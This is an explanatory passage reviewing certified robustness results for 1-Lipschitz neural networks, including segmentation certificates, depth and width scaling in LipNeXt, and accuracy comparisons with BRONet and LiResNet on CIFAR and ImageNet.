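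In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) used the Orthogonium library to build a 1-Lipschitz version of DeepLabV3, a convolutional network that assigns a class to every pixel. On 128-by-128 images, it took 2.36 times as long to train as the unconstrained network when batches had 30 images, but only 1.09 times as long when they had 100. The overhead shrinks because the network computes its kernels once per update, regardless of batch size.

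Segmentation also needs a different certificate, because one perturbation can attack many pixels at once. Let $R_k$ be the certified radius of pixel $k$. To change its class, an attacker must move that pixel's logits by at least $R_k$. Different pixels have separate logits, so the squared distances add, and an attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ can change pixels 1 to $n$ only if

$$R_1^2+R_2^2+\dots+R_n^2\le\varepsilon^2 .$$

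Sorting the pixels by radius and adding from the smallest gives the worst case. If every pixel had a radius of 0.001, a budget of 0.1 could change at most 10,000 pixels, about 1% of a 1,024-by-1,024 image.

On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes at that resolution, the network certified 81.8% pixel accuracy at a radius of 0.1 and 77.3% at 0.17. However, much of a street scene is road, buildings and sky, and the guarantee for small objects is weak. For people, the overlap between predicted and true regions was 47.4% without an attack, but the certificate at radius 0.1 guarantees only 3.8%.

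Massena and colleagues also trained the network for accuracy alone, and it reached 92.1% pixel accuracy, close to the unconstrained version's 94.4%. Its average overlap per class was much lower, at 51.8% against 64.6%. The network has four stages with 64 to 512 channels and divides the sum at each skip connection by the number of branches, which weakens gradients as described earlier. They did not vary the network's depth or width on Cityscapes, so these results provide little evidence about the effect of either.

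### Depth and width in LipNeXt

Of these studies, only *LipNeXt* varies depth and width separately over a large range. Its networks have between 8 and 128 blocks, with 32 as the standard depth. Each block has two orthogonal matrices and shifts some channels by one pixel, so a network with depth $d$ and width $w$ has about $2dw^2$ parameters.

The shifts replace convolutions that process each channel separately. The paper justifies this with a theorem that such a convolution preserves norms under wrap-around padding only if its kernel has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. The theorem holds for a kernel of width $k$ when the image is at least $2k-1$ pixels wide, but not for very small images. For example, the kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) also preserves every norm on a signal of three values. This doesn't affect the certificates, because a shift preserves norms on an image of any size.

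The final pooling step replaces each channel with the Euclidean norm of its values. Like the blocks, it preserves the gradient norm during backpropagation. Its Jacobian has one row of norm 1 per channel, and no two rows have nonzero entries in the same column, so $JJ^T=I$.

LipNeXt also has a different way of training its orthogonal matrices. Instead of computing them from unconstrained parameters, it updates each orthogonal matrix $X$ directly:

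$$X\leftarrow X\exp(\Delta),$$

where $\Delta$ equals minus its own transpose, so $\exp(\Delta)$ is orthogonal. The updates are small, and a few terms of the exponential series are usually enough. When the norm of $\Delta$ is below 0.05, the method keeps three terms, and each update can then stretch a vector by at most about two parts in ten million. After each pass through the data, the method resets $X$ to the nearest orthogonal matrix. Leaving out this reset lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73.2% to 72.3%. No experiment trained the same network with a conventional parameterization, so it is unclear how much accuracy the optimizer itself adds. Its clearest benefit is lower cost.

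The scaling experiments used 400 ImageNet classes and a radius of 1. The table gives certified accuracy, in percent, by parameter count and depth. Within a row, deeper networks are narrower.

| Parameters | 8 layers | 16 layers | 32 layers | 64 layers | 128 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64M | 22.4 | – | 22.9 | – | – |
| 128M | – | 24.7 | 24.5 | – | – |
| 256M | – | – | 26.2 | – | – |
| 512M | – | – | 28.2 | 26.9 | – |
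| 1B | 28.6 | 29.2 | 30.0 | 29.6 | 28.9 or 26.8 |

At 32 layers, each doubling of the parameter count through greater width adds 1.6 to 2.0 points of accuracy, with no sign of levelling off. At a fixed width of 2,048, doubling the depth helps less each time, adding 2.3 points from 8 to 16 layers, 1.5 from 16 to 32 and 0.7 from 32 to 64. With a billion parameters, networks of 8 and 32 layers differ by only 1.4 points. The gains "without saturation" that *LipNeXt* reports therefore come mostly from width.

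The result at 128 layers is uncertain because the paper lists the network with 128 layers and a width of 2,048 twice, with certified accuracies of 26.8% and 28.9%. Going from 64 to 128 layers adds another 2 points if the higher figure is right, but doesn't help if the lower one is. In either case, quadrupling the depth of a 32-layer network of width 2,048 helps less than doubling its width, which results in the same parameter count.

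Even the lower figure shows no collapse like that of the 40-layer BCOP and Cayley networks. A network that preserves gradient norms can thus train at 128 layers without skip connections. LipNeXt also differs from those networks in its optimizer, block and training data, so we cannot tell which difference prevents the collapse.

Two smaller experiments relate to explanations from earlier sections. Taking the absolute value of all channels instead of three-quarters of them lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.7 points, which the paper attributes to the loss of the identity mapping. Zero padding worked slightly better than circular padding, as it did in the LOT networks, but circular padding was better by 0.6 points once the network received explicit information about position. Zero padding may therefore help orthogonal networks by marking the image border, even though it preserves norms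 less exactly.

Width, too, needs data to be useful. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, doubling the width raised certified accuracy at 36/255 from 71.2% to 73.2% but lowered it at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Scaling up further raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy, a pattern known as robust overfitting. With generated images, a 512-million-parameter network again did better than a 256-million-parameter one. This supports the view that generated images help by reducing overfitting, at least in large networks.

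### The highest certified accuracies

The table compares the networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with accuracies in percent. LiResNet here means the version with dense layers.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, 36/255 | CIFAR-10, 108/255 | CIFAR-100, 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 83M | no | 81.0 | 69.8 | 42.9 | 40.2 |
| BRONet | 68M | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 42.5 | 40.2 |
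| LipNeXt | 64M | no | 81.5 | 71.2 | 45.9 | 41.3 |
| LipNeXt | 256M | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 43.3 | 44.1 |
| LiResNet | 83M | yes | 87.0 | 78.1 | 53.5 | 50.1 |
| BRONet | 68M | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 54.5 | 49.1 |
| LipNeXt | 256M | yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 54.9 | 51.2 |
| LipNeXt | 512M | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 55.8 | 55.2 |

For ImageNet, the table gives clean and certified accuracy at 36/255.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | Certified |
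|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 83M | yes | 49.0 | 38.3 |
| BRONet | 86M | no | 49.3 | 37.6 |
| BRONet | 86M | yes | 52.3 | 40.7 |
| LipNeXt | 1B | no | 55.9 | 40.3 |
| LipNeXt | 2B | no | 57.0 | 41.2 |

LipNeXt has the highest certified accuracy at 36/255 on all three datasets. When both networks have about 65 million parameters and use no generated images, it leads BRONet by only 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.1 on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, the largest LipNeXt network scores only half a point higher than BRONet trained with generated images, despite having 23 times as many parameters.

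These certificates are deterministic. Randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and certifies the majority vote, can reach higher certified accuracy but is much slower and leaves a small chance of error. In the comparison by Hu and colleagues at a radius of 0.25 on CIFAR-10, their network reached 69.5% and the best smoothing method 79.3%.

### Why comparisons across papers mislead

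Differences in training data can easily be mistaken for differences in architecture. The main comparison in the 2024 recipe is between 78.1% on CIFAR-10, achieved with generated images, and the results of earlier networks, most of which were trained without such images. Most of the lead disappears when the generated images are removed.

Which network ranks higher can depend on the radius. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, a 2022 network of almost-orthogonal layers has a certified accuracy of 64.0% at 36/255, far below LipNeXt, but its 49.0% at 108/255 is higher than that of either LipNeXt network. On ImageNet, LipNeXt uses a separately trained network for each of the two radii tested. The two-billion-parameter network has a clean accuracy of 57.0% when trained for 36/255 and 41.0% when trained for a radius of 1.

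Parameter counts are a poor guide to computation. On the same machine, one pass through ImageNet takes 8.9 minutes for LipNeXt with a billion parameters and 10.5 minutes for BRONet with 86 million, because LipNeXt can use low-precision arithmetic and needs no Fourier transforms. Training length also varies, as Lai's group trained BRONet for 800 passes through the CIFAR data and LipConvnet for 200.

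Brau and colleagues decline to rank the methods because the best choice depends on the available memory and computation, the architecture and the target radius. They refer readers to a 2024 comparison by Prach and others, which measured memory use and speed as well as certified accuracy.

Certificates can also differ in numerical reliability. LiResNet and the first layers of BRONet rely on the power method, which can overstate the certified radius if it stops early. LipNeXt avoids this problem, but Brau and colleagues point out that because it trains in low precision, whether its bound is valid depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. Rounding errors would compound with depth. If rounding let each of 128 layers stretch distances by 0.1%, the whole network could stretch them by almost 14%.
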